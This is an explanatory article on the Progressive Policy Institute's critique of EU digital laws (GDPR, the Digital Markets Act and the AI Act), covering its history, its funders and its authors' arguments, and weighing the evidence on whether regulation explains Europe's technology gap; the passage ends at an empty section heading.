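# The Progressive Policy Institute's criticism of EU digital regulation and the AI Act

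## The institute, its work in Europe and the EU laws it criticises

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., on the centrist wing of the Democratic Party. Since at least 2014, it has argued that European rules for technology companies do little for European innovation and would be a bad model for the United States. It now focuses its criticism on three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets conduct rules in advance for the largest online platforms; and the AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence systems according to their risk.

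The Progressive Policy Institute describes itself as pro-worker, pro-business and pro-innovation, and claims close ties to "pragmatic Democrats in Congress". An American version of the European rules would probably need their votes.

### Origins and authors

PPI grew out of a dispute over the direction of the Democratic Party. After Ronald Reagan's landslide re-election in 1984, the party organiser Al From used donations from wealthy benefactors to start the Democratic Leadership Council (DLC), which backed moderate "New Democrats", according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Minting New Democrats*. The DLC set up PPI as its research arm in 1989, and the Wall Street financier Michael Steinhardt chaired the board. PPI's founder and president, Will Marshall, helped start the DLC in 1985 and was its first policy director, according to PPI's *Will Marshall* page. He also edited *Mandate for Change*,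 the policy book PPI produced for Bill Clinton's first term.

Five other authors are important to the criticism of EU rules. Michael Mandel, an economist, was PPI's chief economic strategist by 2015 and argued against European regulation on innovation grounds in articles from 2014 and 2015. The tax filings on ProPublica's page *The Third Way Foundation Inc*, PPI's legal name, list Mandel as chief economist, Jordan Shapiro as a director in 2022 and Diana Moss as a vice president from 2023. Such filings cover officers and the better-paid staff, so they don't reliably show when anyone arrived or left. Andrew Fung appears on PPI's publication lists as Mandel's co-author, for instance on reports about app-related jobs in Argentina (2024) and Mexico (2025). In April 2015 Ken Propp was legal counsel at the US Mission to the EU and spoke to a PPI delegation over dinner in Brussels.

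### From the "European cloud" to the Brussels office

PPI's European contacts go back to the 1990s, when it helped organise the "Third Way" talks between Clinton's circle and Tony Blair's. Marshall dates its emphasis on data and digital growth to about 2011. In April 2014 PPI took a bipartisan group of congressional staff and policy analysts to Paris, Brussels and Berlin, and a month later Marshall drew on the trip in an article for The Wall Street Journal.

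Marshall (2014), in *European Regulators Take Aim at U.S. Tech Companies*, warned of a new protectionism. He considered its worst form to be the "European cloud", a proposed communications network that would keep data from travelling to servers outside the continent. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telephone company, was promoting the idea. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had increased political support for it, and Chancellor Angela Merkel had endorsed a European network after reports that the National Security Agency may have monitored her phone. Marshall objected that such a network would benefit European cloud providers and raise costs for everyone else. He made the same objection to "data localization", a requirement that companies build servers in each country where they do business. He argued that small European firms would suffer too, because the open internet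 gave them access to foreign markets they could not otherwise reach.

The trade complaint rested on a claim about growth. Marshall cited a study by PPI and the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, which found that Americans used more than three times as much data per head as Germans and six times as much as Italians. The gap was smaller but still substantial when the study excluded consumer video. Marshall wrote that some European regulators had chosen to punish American companies instead of trying to catch up. The examples were two small fines on Google, one of roughly $1.2 million in Spain and one of about $200,000 in France.

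In the article, Marshall accepted that some European worries were genuine. He acknowledged that some American companies had handled customer data poorly, and he attributed much of the privacy dispute to culture, since Europeans regard privacy as a fundamental right. He asked President Obama to reassure Europeans about surveillance and privacy, and to finish the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), the trade agreement then under negotiation.

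Marshall predicted that upending "Safe Harbor", the arrangement that let some 3,000 American companies transfer Europeans' personal data to the US, would devastate US internet companies. The EU's Court of Justice struck Safe Harbor down in October 2015. Companies turned to standard contracts and, from 2016, to a successor agreement, and the American internet industry kept growing. The prediction was wrong as Marshall phrased it, but how much a complete halt to transfers would have cost is unknown, because none occurred.

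A second trip followed in April 2015. Marshall (2015), in *PPI Returns from 2015 Digital Trade Mission to Europe*, reported that PPI had taken 12 senior House and Senate staffers to London, Brussels and Berlin. They worked for members of Congress who oversaw trade, privacy, copyright and technology. PPI wanted to learn about the EU's planned "digital single market" and to argue that digital trade deserved the same legal protection as trade in physical goods. Marshall wrote that data flows between the United States and the EU were 50 percent larger than those between the United States and Asia, and that 61 percent of American services exports (he wrote of the services surplus) travelled digitally. The threats he named included data localization, taxes on data flows, strict privacy rules and disputes over "platform competition", which the DMA would later cover.

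In Brussels the group met Eric Peters and Tamas Kenessey, two officials from the European Commission's department for digital policy, who said that the single market was the EU's top priority and would let start-ups grow to continental scale. Paul Hofheinz, president of the Lisbon Council and PPI's partner there, joined Propp for the dinner, where they discussed TTIP's difficulties and the EU's internal divisions over digital policy. There was more disagreement in Berlin, where two Green politicians, Konstantin von Notz and Dieter Janecek, defended the draft that became the GDPR and traced German support for it to the country's experience of secret police. Marshall recorded "a lively debate" at the association of German newspaper and magazine publishers, which was fighting Google over copyright. The staffers therefore heard the case for European rules from its supporters, although PPI chose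 the itinerary and released two of Mandel's policy briefs, on taxing intangible goods and on copyright, around the same time.

PPI then opened an office in Brussels. Tucker (2016) introduced its director, Michael Quigley, in *PPI Announces Opening of European Office in Brussels*. Quigley was a consultant who had spent more than ten years advising companies on their dealings with the EU, and his work for PPI was to cover data-driven innovation, competition policy, trade and taxation. Two years later, PPI opened a Berlin office in partnership with the German think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, which Tucker (2018) announced in *PPI Announces New Office Opening in Berlin, Germany*. By then, PPI had hosted people from more than 70 congressional, gubernatorial and mayoral offices on its programmes.

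Judging by the titles of their recent work, PPI's European offices now seem to focus on electoral politics, not technology. PPI currently lists offices in the United Kingdom, the EU and Ukraine, and no longer mentions Berlin. In mid-2026 its *European Union* page showed one project, on renewing centre-left parties, and one article, by Claire Ainsley for the French Fondation Jean-Jaurès, on a "third left" of "sovereign citizens". Ainsley's op-ed for The Mirror in November 2026 was about Brexit campaigns. PPI's writing on European technology is done separately, through Mandel. *EU App Economy* (Mandel 2023), for example, looks at app-related jobs and skills in the EU and compares the share of women among information technology professionals there and in the United States. It is part of a ten-year-old series.

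### Who pays for it

PPI does not publish a list of its donors, and its tax filings do not include their names. The filings show revenue of $11.1 million in 2024, up from $3.9 million in 2019 and under $1 million in 2010. Contributions made up 87 percent of the 2024 total. Almost all public information about technology companies' support for PPI comes from the companies themselves.

In 2019 MapLight's *Facebook, Google and Amazon Pour Money Into Policy Shops*, an investigation published with Fast Company, found that all three companies had donated to PPI the year before. MapLight reported the donations alongside a March 2019 PPI blog post opposing Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up the largest technology companies, a plan PPI expected European regulators to applaud. In August 2021 the watchdog Tech Transparency Project's database, *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding*, counted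 at least 771 organisations that had received money from one or more of the three companies since 2015. PPI was one of only 58 funded by all three.

Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists PPI among the groups to which its public policy office paid $10,000 or more. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), which lists the recipients of its most substantial policy contributions, has an entry for the "Third Way Foundation", separate from the better-known think tank Third Way. This is almost certainly PPI, since Cause IQ's *Progressive Policy Institute (PPI)* gives the foundation's name as an alternative name for the institute. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists PPI among the third-party groups it "worked with" in 2025, but does not say that it paid each of them. All three companies are now gatekeepers, meaning that the European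 Commission has designated them as subject to the DMA.

OpenAI joined PPI's donors in 2026. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million for 14 projects, one of them PPI's design for a system of benefits that would follow workers from job to job. Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) reported the grants for the news site Semafor, and PPI publicised the story in *PPI in Semafor* (2026). OpenAI did not say how much PPI would receive. An even split would come to about $71,000 per project, well under one percent of PPI's revenue in 2024. PPI's project does not concern European regulation.

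None of this shows how much of PPI's budget comes from technology companies, or whether any of them paid for work on Europe. Amazon's list also includes Public Knowledge and the Consumer Federation of America, two consumer groups that have often opposed the large platforms, so being on a company's list does not prove agreement with it. Still, Amazon states that it expects its support to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests", and weaker EU-style rules are in a gatekeeper's interest.

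PPI has answered questions about its funding at least once, over "Investment Heroes", its annual ranking of companies by US investment. Amazon came first in 2021 and advertised the result. The Federalist's *How Amazon Used Politico Playbook To Trumpet An Award* (2021) relays a Bloomberg story in which PPI's chief economic strategist acknowledged "general funding from some of the companies on the heroes list". He said the ranking uses only public data and a method others can replicate. The Federalist, a conservative outlet that was attacking the arrangement, conceded that this was probably true. This is a fair defence of a ranking, but policy arguments depend more on which comparisons an author picks, and the funding gives readers a reason to check those comparisons.

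### The three laws

The GDPR, in force since May 2018, applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, from a village dentist to Google. Personal data means information about an identifiable living person. The law also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. An organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. It may collect only what its stated purpose requires, and it must normally report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours if the breach puts people at risk. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it, transfer it elsewhere or, in many cases, erase it. Data may leave the EU if the destination protects it adequately or the exporter supplies safeguards, whereas the "European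 cloud" would have blocked such transfers. National authorities enforce the GDPR. In cross-border cases, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment, which for many American companies is Ireland. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and half of that for less serious breaches.

The DMA, adopted in 2022, applies only to gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store or social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company may contest the presumption. The Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta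 and Microsoft in September 2023 and Booking in May 2024. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' in search results, or combine personal data from separate services without the user's consent. It must let users remove pre-installed apps and let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. These are *ex ante* rules, which forbid or require conduct in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove harm in each case as it would under ordinary competition law. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for a repeated infringement. For systematic violations, the Commission can order a company to sell part of its business.

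The AI Act, a law of 2024, sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. "High-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, stay legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use such systems have lighter duties. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. Most other software, such as spam filters, carries few or no new obligations. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, also require safety evaluations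 and reports of serious incidents. Like the GDPR, the act covers foreign companies that sell into the EU. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify and delay parts of the EU's digital laws, reopened the timetable for the rest. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other violations. The cap is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms.

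## The claim that regulation holds back European technology

Michael Mandel set out PPI's explanation for Europe's weakness in technology in November 2014, before any of these laws was in force. The GDPR was still a draft, and the European Parliament was about to vote on whether Google should have to spin off its search engine. *Europe should focus on spurring European tech growth* (Mandel, 2014) argued that the vote missed the real question of why Europe had produced no Amazon, Samsung or Alibaba. It advised Europe to spend more on research, make life easier for entrepreneurs and use more data.

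### Mandel's argument

In 2012 Europe spent about 2 percent of its gross domestic product on research and development, while the United States spent almost 3 percent. European leaders had promised to reach 3 percent by 2020, but Mandel saw little or no progress towards that goal.

Mandel's second comparison used the Global Entrepreneurship Index, which scores countries on factors such as cultural attitudes and the availability of risk capital. The United States scored highest, at 85. EU countries had a GDP-weighted average of 60.1 and a median of 54.5. Mandel wrote that some large countries, such as Italy, made it exceedingly difficult to start a business, and he suggested "relaxing a difficult regulatory environment in some countries". This is the only passage in the article that blames regulation for Europe's lag, and it refers to national rules on starting a company, not EU technology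 law.

For its last comparison, PPI used a study by Cisco, the network equipment maker, to calculate monthly data use per person. Americans used 58.3 gigabytes, the French 22.6 and Germans 18.9. For business use alone, the figures were 8.5 gigabytes in the United States, 4.5 in Germany and 3.7 in France. Mandel treated data use as a stand-in for the size of an internet company's potential market, reasoning that people who do more online are better customers for online services, so start-ups among them can grow faster. He had already complained that official figures overlook this kind of activity. PPI's *Booming Data Economy Puts EU to the Test* (2013) gives the example of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which reported what businesses spent on buildings and equipment but not on databases. Mandel proposed encouraging Europeans to use more data but did not explain how.

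Data use is only a rough guide to market size. Businesses accounted for just 4 of the 39 gigabytes that separated Americans from Germans, so most of the difference came from consumers, and streamed video uses far more data than search, payments or business software. Low data use can be a result of a weak technology sector as well as a cause of it. Netflix opened in Germany and France only in September 2014, so people there probably used less data partly because they had less to watch. If all of the EU's roughly 500 million people had used data at the French rate, their total would still have been about 60 percent of the American one, which is a large market for any company able to sell across all of it.

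In a March 2026 interview, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Policy Shifts From Innovation to Economic Payoff*, Mandel said there was "no sign in the data" that "multiple layers of regulation" had sped up European productivity growth. He spent most of the interview on the United States, where he saw rapid productivity growth in the information sector and almost none in physical industries such as construction and manufacturing. He wanted the federal government to fund data centres and energy, and to let states and regions compete to meet national goals, much as Chinese provinces do.

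### The gap since 2014

Europe's R&D spending as a share of GDP has barely changed since Mandel wrote, while America's has risen. In 2024 the United States spent 3.4 percent of GDP on R&D and the EU 2.1 percent, according to the *Executive Summary* from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science. Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025) puts the EU figure slightly higher, at 2.2 percent, only 0.1 percentage points above 2014. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculated that total EU spending, adjusted for purchasing power, fell from 70 percent of the American total in 2014 to 60 percent in 2024. The EU now hopes to reach its 3 percent target by 2030. The European Commission estimates that this would take another €560 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth*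 (2026).

The EU average combines countries with very different R&D intensity. Eurostat puts it at 3.6 percent of GDP in Sweden, which is above the American level, 3.1 percent in Germany and 0.5 percent in Romania. All three countries apply the same EU digital laws, so those laws are unlikely to explain the differences.

According to the OECD, EU output per hour fell from roughly 90 percent of the American level in 2000 to 75 percent in 2024, although the exact gap depends on which year's prices are used. EU productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year between 2010 and 2019, and the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) implies a slightly lower American rate, so Europe fell behind mainly before 2010 and after 2019. The losses before 2010 predate all three laws. Those after 2019 came after the GDPR took effect, but they also coincided with the pandemic and the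 jump in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The latest productivity figures are mixed. In 2024 productivity grew by 2.2 percent in the United States and 0.2 percent in the EU, but preliminary estimates for 2025 are much closer, at 1.7 and 1.4 percent. In the first quarter of 2026 EU productivity was only 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU labour productivity growth slows sharply, Ireland suffers steepest decline*. Foreign multinationals make Irish output swing widely, which distorts the European total. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* adjusted for this and found that productivity per hour grew by 0.6 percent in the euro area.

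The Kent Clark Center's *Europe’s Lagging Tech Sector* quotes a 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi attributes most of the productivity gap to the tech sector and counts only four European companies among the world's top 50 in technology.

The economist Paul Krugman accepts that the gap comes from technology but doubts that it matters as much as people think. In *Europe's Tech Lag*, he points out that statisticians have no firm way to value a computer that is a thousand times faster than an old one. Competition can also pass technological gains on to foreign customers through lower prices. He notes that California's measured productivity has pulled further ahead of the other states than America's has of Europe, yet people in Texas do not seem alarmed. The argument is weaker where a few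 American companies keep most of the gains as profit, a point Krugman partly concedes. It also does not address Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, which worries many European governments.

### From a gap to a cause

There are three separate claims here: that Europe lags, that regulation has not closed the gap, and that regulation caused it. PPI's figures from 2014 support the first, and newer data confirm it. Mandel's 2026 remark concerns the second. It is consistent with the productivity figures, but it is a weak test of the laws. When he spoke, gatekeepers had been required to comply with the DMA for only two years, and many of the AI Act's duties had not begun. The GDPR protects a right to privacy, and raising productivity was never its main purpose. Even if these laws failed to speed up growth, they did not necessarily slow it.

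Neither the article nor the interview offers evidence that EU technology law caused the gap. The three laws cannot have caused the differences that Mandel measured in 2014, because they all came into force years later. Older European rules, such as the 1995 privacy directive that the GDPR replaced, could have contributed, but Mandel does not make that argument in either place. The newer laws could also have widened an existing gap, which is more plausible but harder to test. Slow productivity growth alone is poor evidence against regulation, because by Mandel's own account American construction and manufacturing stalled too, without any European-style digital rules.

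### Bradford's alternative causes

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has made the best-known argument that digital regulation is not to blame for Europe's lag in technology. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) attributes America's lead to deeper features of its legal system and economy. In a shorter version for the website ProMarket, Bradford sets out what Europe lacks.

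Her first example is market size. Amazon began by selling books to a whole country of English-language readers, whereas a European bookseller faced many languages and sets of national rules. European start-ups can often raise their first funds at home, but they struggle in later rounds and turn to American investors. American universities and pension funds, unlike their European counterparts, have been free to put large sums into risky companies. Bankruptcy is harsher in Europe and carries more stigma, which discourages founders from taking risks.

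Bradford also stresses the role of talent. She cites a National Foundation for American Policy study that found immigrants had founded or co-founded 55 percent of America's billion-dollar companies. The EU attracts less foreign talent and loses some of its own founders to the United States. European employment law also makes it harder to dismiss staff. Several EU countries enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, while California does not, so engineers there move easily between companies and take their knowledge with them.

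This account fits the dates better than one based on the GDPR or the DMA, since most of these differences are decades old. It also fits the fact that large American companies adopted the GDPR as a global standard and kept growing. Their growth is limited evidence, however, because an American start-up can grow at home before it has to deal with EU rules, while a European one faces them from the beginning and has fewer lawyers than a large company. Bradford's article also does not measure how much each cause contributes, so it cannot rule out a modest effect from digital regulation.

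Several of the causes Bradford identifies, such as bankruptcy law, employment law and limits on pension funds, are themselves regulations that governments could relax. Her evidence therefore counts against blaming the EU's digital laws, but it is consistent with Mandel's 2014 complaint that starting a business is too hard in some countries. EU-wide law can even reduce fragmentation. The GDPR replaced separate national privacy laws with one text, although national authorities still enforce it.

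### The 2 percent estimate

A discussion paper from the London School of Economics puts a number on regulation's share. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, or 627 country-years. They estimated how R&D intensity varies with six factors: the share of high-tech industry, public R&D spending, the fragmentation of capital markets, the depth of venture capital, market integration and the strictness of regulation. They then used a method that economists first developed to study wage gaps between groups. In its standard form, each factor's contribution is:

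share of the gap = effect of the factor × (US level − EU level) ÷ (US R&D intensity − EU R&D intensity)

If each extra point of high-tech industry goes with 0.04 points more R&D intensity, and the United States has 12 points more high-tech industry than the EU, this difference would account for about 0.5 points, or half of a one-point gap in R&D intensity. A factor explains little of the gap if it has little effect on R&D or if the EU and the United States hardly differ on it.

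Tomić and Dragičević attribute 51 percent of the gap to fragmented capital markets, 48 percent to industry composition, 34 percent to public R&D, 12 percent to venture capital and 8 percent to market integration. They attribute 1.7 percent to regulation, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 percent. Taken at face value, even the upper end would make regulation a minor cause.

The main reason not to take the 2 percent figure at face value is the way the paper measures regulation. It uses the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which tracks barriers to entry and competition, such as licensing rules for lawyers and architects. The OECD updates the index only about every five years and did not design it to capture the GDPR, the DMA or the AI Act. Guinea, Sharma and colleagues (2025), who blame regulation for much of Europe's lag, acknowledge in a footnote to *Breaking Barriers, Boosting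 Growth*, a brief from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, that the OECD's indices fit the DMA and the AI Act poorly. The 2 percent figure is therefore an estimate for ordinary market regulation and weak evidence about the three laws that PPI criticises.

If strict rules keep technology companies small or scare off investors, the method counts the damage as an effect of less high-tech industry and less venture capital, not of regulation. Public R&D is part of total R&D, so some of its large share is true by definition. The six shares add up to about 155 percent, which the paper attributes to overlap between the factors, so they give a rough ranking at best.

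The paper also claims that the R&D gap widened gradually, from 0.82 points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, and did not widen faster when any of the laws arrived. But by its own averages, the gap was 0.80 points in 2015–17, about the same as in 2005, and 1.22 points in 2019–22. Nearly all of the widening came after 2017, around the time the GDPR took effect. This doesn't show that the GDPR was responsible, because European R&D intensity also rose between those periods, from 1.98 to 2.19 percent. The gap grew because American R&D intensity rose faster, from 2.78 to 3.41 percent. Still, the timing is less reassuring than Tomić and Dragičević suggest.

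Their work on patents has similar limits. European applications in privacy technology grew by 23 percent after the GDPR and American ones by 47 percent. When they count only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, European applications grew by 71 percent and American ones by 44 percent. They treat this as a filter for quality, but it partly measures collaboration across borders, which is easier in a continent of small countries. For the AI Act, their "after" period is the single year 2021, when the Commission had only proposed the law. None of the patent results shows an absolute fall in European invention, which is evidence against the most dramatic claims about regulation, though slower growth would still be harmful.

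### The case against regulation

Many economists and officials think that regulation does real harm, and they have plausible reasons. Compliance takes money and staff away from research. Its costs are partly fixed, so they burden small firms most, and uncertainty about new rules can make companies postpone investment. Draghi's report lists regulatory burden as one of the main causes of Europe's weak competitiveness. But Tordoir, Guttenberg and Redeker (2026) argue in *Europe is chasing the wrong fix for its growth crisis* that member countries have picked the recommendations they like and wrongly settled on red tape as the diagnosis.

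The Kent Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, found support for Draghi's view when it asked a panel of European economists whether EU "bureaucracy and regulations are a substantial constraint on innovation in Europe". Weighted by how confident each respondent was, 73 percent agreed and 9 percent disagreed. A smaller share, 48 percent, agreed that current enforcement of competition policy was failing to promote innovation and growth, while 25 percent disagreed. The conduct of dominant American technology companies was also a substantial constraint according to 48 percent, with 15 percent disagreeing.

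The result on regulation is hard to dismiss because the panellists are economists who know the European evidence. But the question combined bureaucracy with regulation and covered every industry, so a respondent thinking of slow permits or farm paperwork could agree without holding any view on the GDPR. Regulation could also substantially constrain innovation in Europe without explaining the gap with America, and several panellists pointed to scarce venture capital and different attitudes to entrepreneurship.

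*EU Regulatory Hurdles Cost European Businesses About $176 Billion per Year* (2026) takes its figure from The Economist. Its publisher, ITIF, is a Washington think tank that is often harsher on EU rules than PPI. The sum is almost 1 percent of EU GDP and covers environmental and human rights rules as well as data protection. Output per hour in the EU is about 25 percent below the American level, and compliance costs could explain most of that gap only if the innovation they prevent were worth many times the costs themselves. ITIF's figure excludes lost innovation, which nobody has measured well.

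Guinea and colleagues come closest to linking regulation with technology use. They built an index of how widely firms use six digital tools, including cloud computing and electronic invoicing, and compared it with OECD measures of restrictions on trade in services. Across 22 EU countries, firms used less digital technology where restrictions were heavier. Finland and Denmark had high use and fairly light restrictions, while Greece and Latvia had low use and heavy restrictions. They also found that a 10 percent rise in the combined effect of trade restrictions and digital uptake was associated with a 1.3 percent fall in value added, which is the value of a sector's output minus its inputs.

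These are mostly correlations, and richer countries may have both better technology and lighter rules. The comparison is also between EU members from 2014 to 2021, before the DMA and the AI Act existed. The GDPR applied to every country in the sample, so the differences in regulation between countries must come mainly from national rules. Those differences are large. On the OECD's 2023 index of product market regulation, where a higher score means more barriers, Sweden scored 0.7 and Portugal 3.2. Italy, the country Mandel singled out in 2014, scored 3.0.

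## Privacy and platform rules, and the American bills that resemble them

PPI criticizes the GDPR less harshly than it does European rules for platforms. Its main author on privacy, Jordan Shapiro, wanted the United States to pass a national privacy law and thought it could learn from the European one. She had doubts about how such a law would affect an economy in which people exchange their data for many online services.

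### Shapiro's three layers

*Why Digital Privacy Is So Complicated* (Shapiro, May 2022) divides privacy law into three layers. Legal access covers who holds rights over personal data and whether people can see, correct or delete what a company knows about them. Security covers protection against theft and the duty to disclose breaches. Innovation covers the effect of the rules on new products, business models and growth.

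Under this scheme, the United States favours innovation. A company that collects data may generally use or sell it, within the terms of a privacy agreement that most customers struggle to understand. Federal protection comes from separate laws for areas such as health records and children's data, which leave gaps such as the health data collected by fitness trackers, which the health privacy law does not cover. The EU puts the individual's rights first, so companies in effect rent data from the people it describes. China gives people similar rights against companies, but the state can obtain the data at any time.

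Shapiro wrote that light regulation had contributed strongly to America's lead in technology. She offered little evidence for this, and the lead is just as consistent with Bradford's explanations, such as deeper capital markets and a larger home market. The framework shows which layer each country favours, but it cannot settle the matter because its layers have no units for measuring, for example, how much a right to deletion reduces innovation.

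Shapiro thought that the GDPR's clearer rules on data protection benefited companies as well as consumers, and that its exemptions for research left room for some kinds of innovation. Her main concern was data minimisation, the requirement to collect only the data needed for a stated purpose. She wanted more research on how this requirement fits with machine learning, which depends on large, representative datasets. She also grouped the EU with China and India as places that practise data localisation. That overstates the EU's restrictions, since the GDPR lets data leave the EU under safeguards.

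Shapiro was sceptical of consent, on which much privacy law relies. She argued that nobody has time to read the terms of every website, so ticking a box gives only an "illusion of control", a phrase she took from the legal scholar Neil Richards. She suggested a compromise in which companies would keep control of the data they need to run their services, but users could see it, update it or have it removed. She also wanted stronger security requirements.

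Two months later, Shapiro (2022), in *Digital Privacy in America*, applied the framework to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan bill that had just cleared a House committee. On legal access, she found the bill very similar to foreign laws. Companies would need "affirmative express consent" to collect data, and people could access, correct, delete and transfer their data and opt out of targeted advertising. The bill would ban targeted advertising to children. Unlike the GDPR, it would not apply to government. On security, large data collectors would have to appoint a data protection officer and assess risks in advance, much as in Europe.

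Shapiro's view of the innovation layer was mixed. A single federal law would spare companies the cost of complying with different state laws, and the bill exempted small data holders unless they earned half their revenue from selling data. But the right to opt out could hurt advertisers and data brokers. The bill also called for a study of a single portal for opting out everywhere at once, and she thought such a portal might bankrupt industries that rely on the data.

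Shapiro concluded that the GDPR had "filled an important gap in regulating consumer privacy", but that after four years its effects on innovation, and even its success in protecting consumers, were still unclear. That uncertainty is a reason for caution about copying the law. She called the new rights in the ADPPA an essential step and urged Congress to consider other models too, including technologies that protect privacy by design.

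### What the GDPR costs and what it protects

Shapiro cited two studies of the GDPR's economic effects. One, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that the law reduced the number of apps in Google's Play store and discouraged new entries. The other, from the University of Oxford, found that the law hurt small businesses' profits most. Shapiro did not say how large these effects were. The second finding fits the argument that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most.

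Neither finding measures lost innovation. A count of apps gives an abandoned torch app that copied its users' contact lists the same weight as a useful new product. How much consumers lost depends on which apps disappeared and whether anyone would have used the ones that never arrived. A fall in profits is also ambiguous. A law that requires permission to sell data is partly meant to reduce the earnings of companies that sold it without permission, but the same fall is a loss if a company never misused data and just had to pay for lawyers and paperwork.

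The GDPR's benefits are harder to measure than its costs. Shapiro looked for figures on data breaches since the law took effect and found none, so she had no measured benefits to compare with the costs she could cite. This lack of data leaves the size of the benefits uncertain but doesn't show that they were small.

The DMA requires gatekeepers to ask users before combining their data. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), prepared for the first review of the DMA, reports that more than 45 percent of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and that refusals reach 90 percent in some situations. Many people evidently use a choice when they get one, so consent is not always as empty as Shapiro feared. But the document warns that the design of a consent screen can significantly change the result. The figures show a demand for privacy but do not measure any harm that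 refusing prevented.

PPI has also published a commercial argument for an American privacy law. Propp (2020) wrote *Privacy Wars* just before the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Privacy Shield, which had replaced Safe Harbor and had more than 5,300 participating companies. He argued that a comprehensive American law would help convince Brussels that the two systems were broadly compatible. He saw some resemblance to the GDPR as an advantage because it would make data transfers more legally secure. He also recommended stronger oversight of surveillance. The court struck down Privacy Shield that July, largely because of American surveillance, which a consumer privacy law would not have changed.

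The ADPPA never became law. In 2026 House Republicans proposed the SECURE Data Act, which Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, presented as an alternative to the European approach. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the bill would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Companies would need consent in advance only for sensitive data. The bill would also override related state laws, and 22 states now have their own privacy laws.

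The SECURE Data Act has a data minimisation rule worded much like the European one. Companies could collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. The GDPR goes further by also requiring a legal ground for using the data. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that a company could write almost any purpose into a policy that few people read. She called the provision a step back from earlier bipartisan bills. Cliff Bentz, a Republican, admitted at the hearing that he often scrolls through such policies and clicks "yes", which is the problem Shapiro had described. The bill would provide the single national standard Shapiro wanted, but with weaker rights for individuals than the ADPPA. In June 2026 it was still before a House subcommittee.

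### Mandel's argument about platforms

Michael Mandel made PPI's basic argument against platform regulation in May 2015, seven years before the EU adopted the DMA. In *Playing Digital Catch-Up with the US* (Mandel 2015), he compared Europe to a runner who is losing because of a pebble in his shoe and can either take it out or trip his competitor.

Mandel's "pebbles" were national rules that made it hard to sell online across European borders. He asked readers to imagine a New Yorker who could not buy from a website in New Jersey, or had to pay more. Because of these rules, European start-ups struggled to reach a viable size. Established companies had often lobbied to keep the barriers because they feared cheaper online rivals. The Commission was about to publish its plan for a digital single market, and Mandel supported its aim of removing the barriers.

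Mandel objected to a second, rumoured part of the plan. News reports suggested that the Commission would start to regulate large platforms, including Google search, Facebook, Amazon, eBay and Etsy, as public utilities. Mandel thought Europe's own start-ups would conclude from this that success was unwelcome. He also wrote that European politicians feared the market power of platforms "with little evidence".

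The first half of the argument has held up well. Bradford, who defends European digital regulation, also regards fragmented markets as a main cause of Europe's weakness. But the EU can remove barriers while regulating platforms, and has tried to do both, so the case against platform rules needs separate support.

The Progressive Policy Institute's criticism is weaker when applied to the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA bans particular kinds of conduct and does not generally set prices, as utility regulators often do. It also does not apply to eBay or Etsy. Its size thresholds are far above any start-up, so it is unlikely to deter founders. Large platforms also compete with companies that depend on them, and many of those companies are American. Yelp, DuckDuckGo and the start-up investor Y Combinator all support the American bill that most resembles the DMA. A rule that stops Google from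 favouring its own services may help them as much as it helps any European company.

The remark about market power has held up worst. The US government has since won two antitrust cases against Google, as Coniglio, Dufault and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their letter *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act*. PPI's position has also shifted. Moss (2024) wrote in *In Search of a Competition Policy for the Digital Sector* that the economics of digital markets foster concentration and market power, and that antitrust enforcers had been slow to respond.

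### PPI and the DMA

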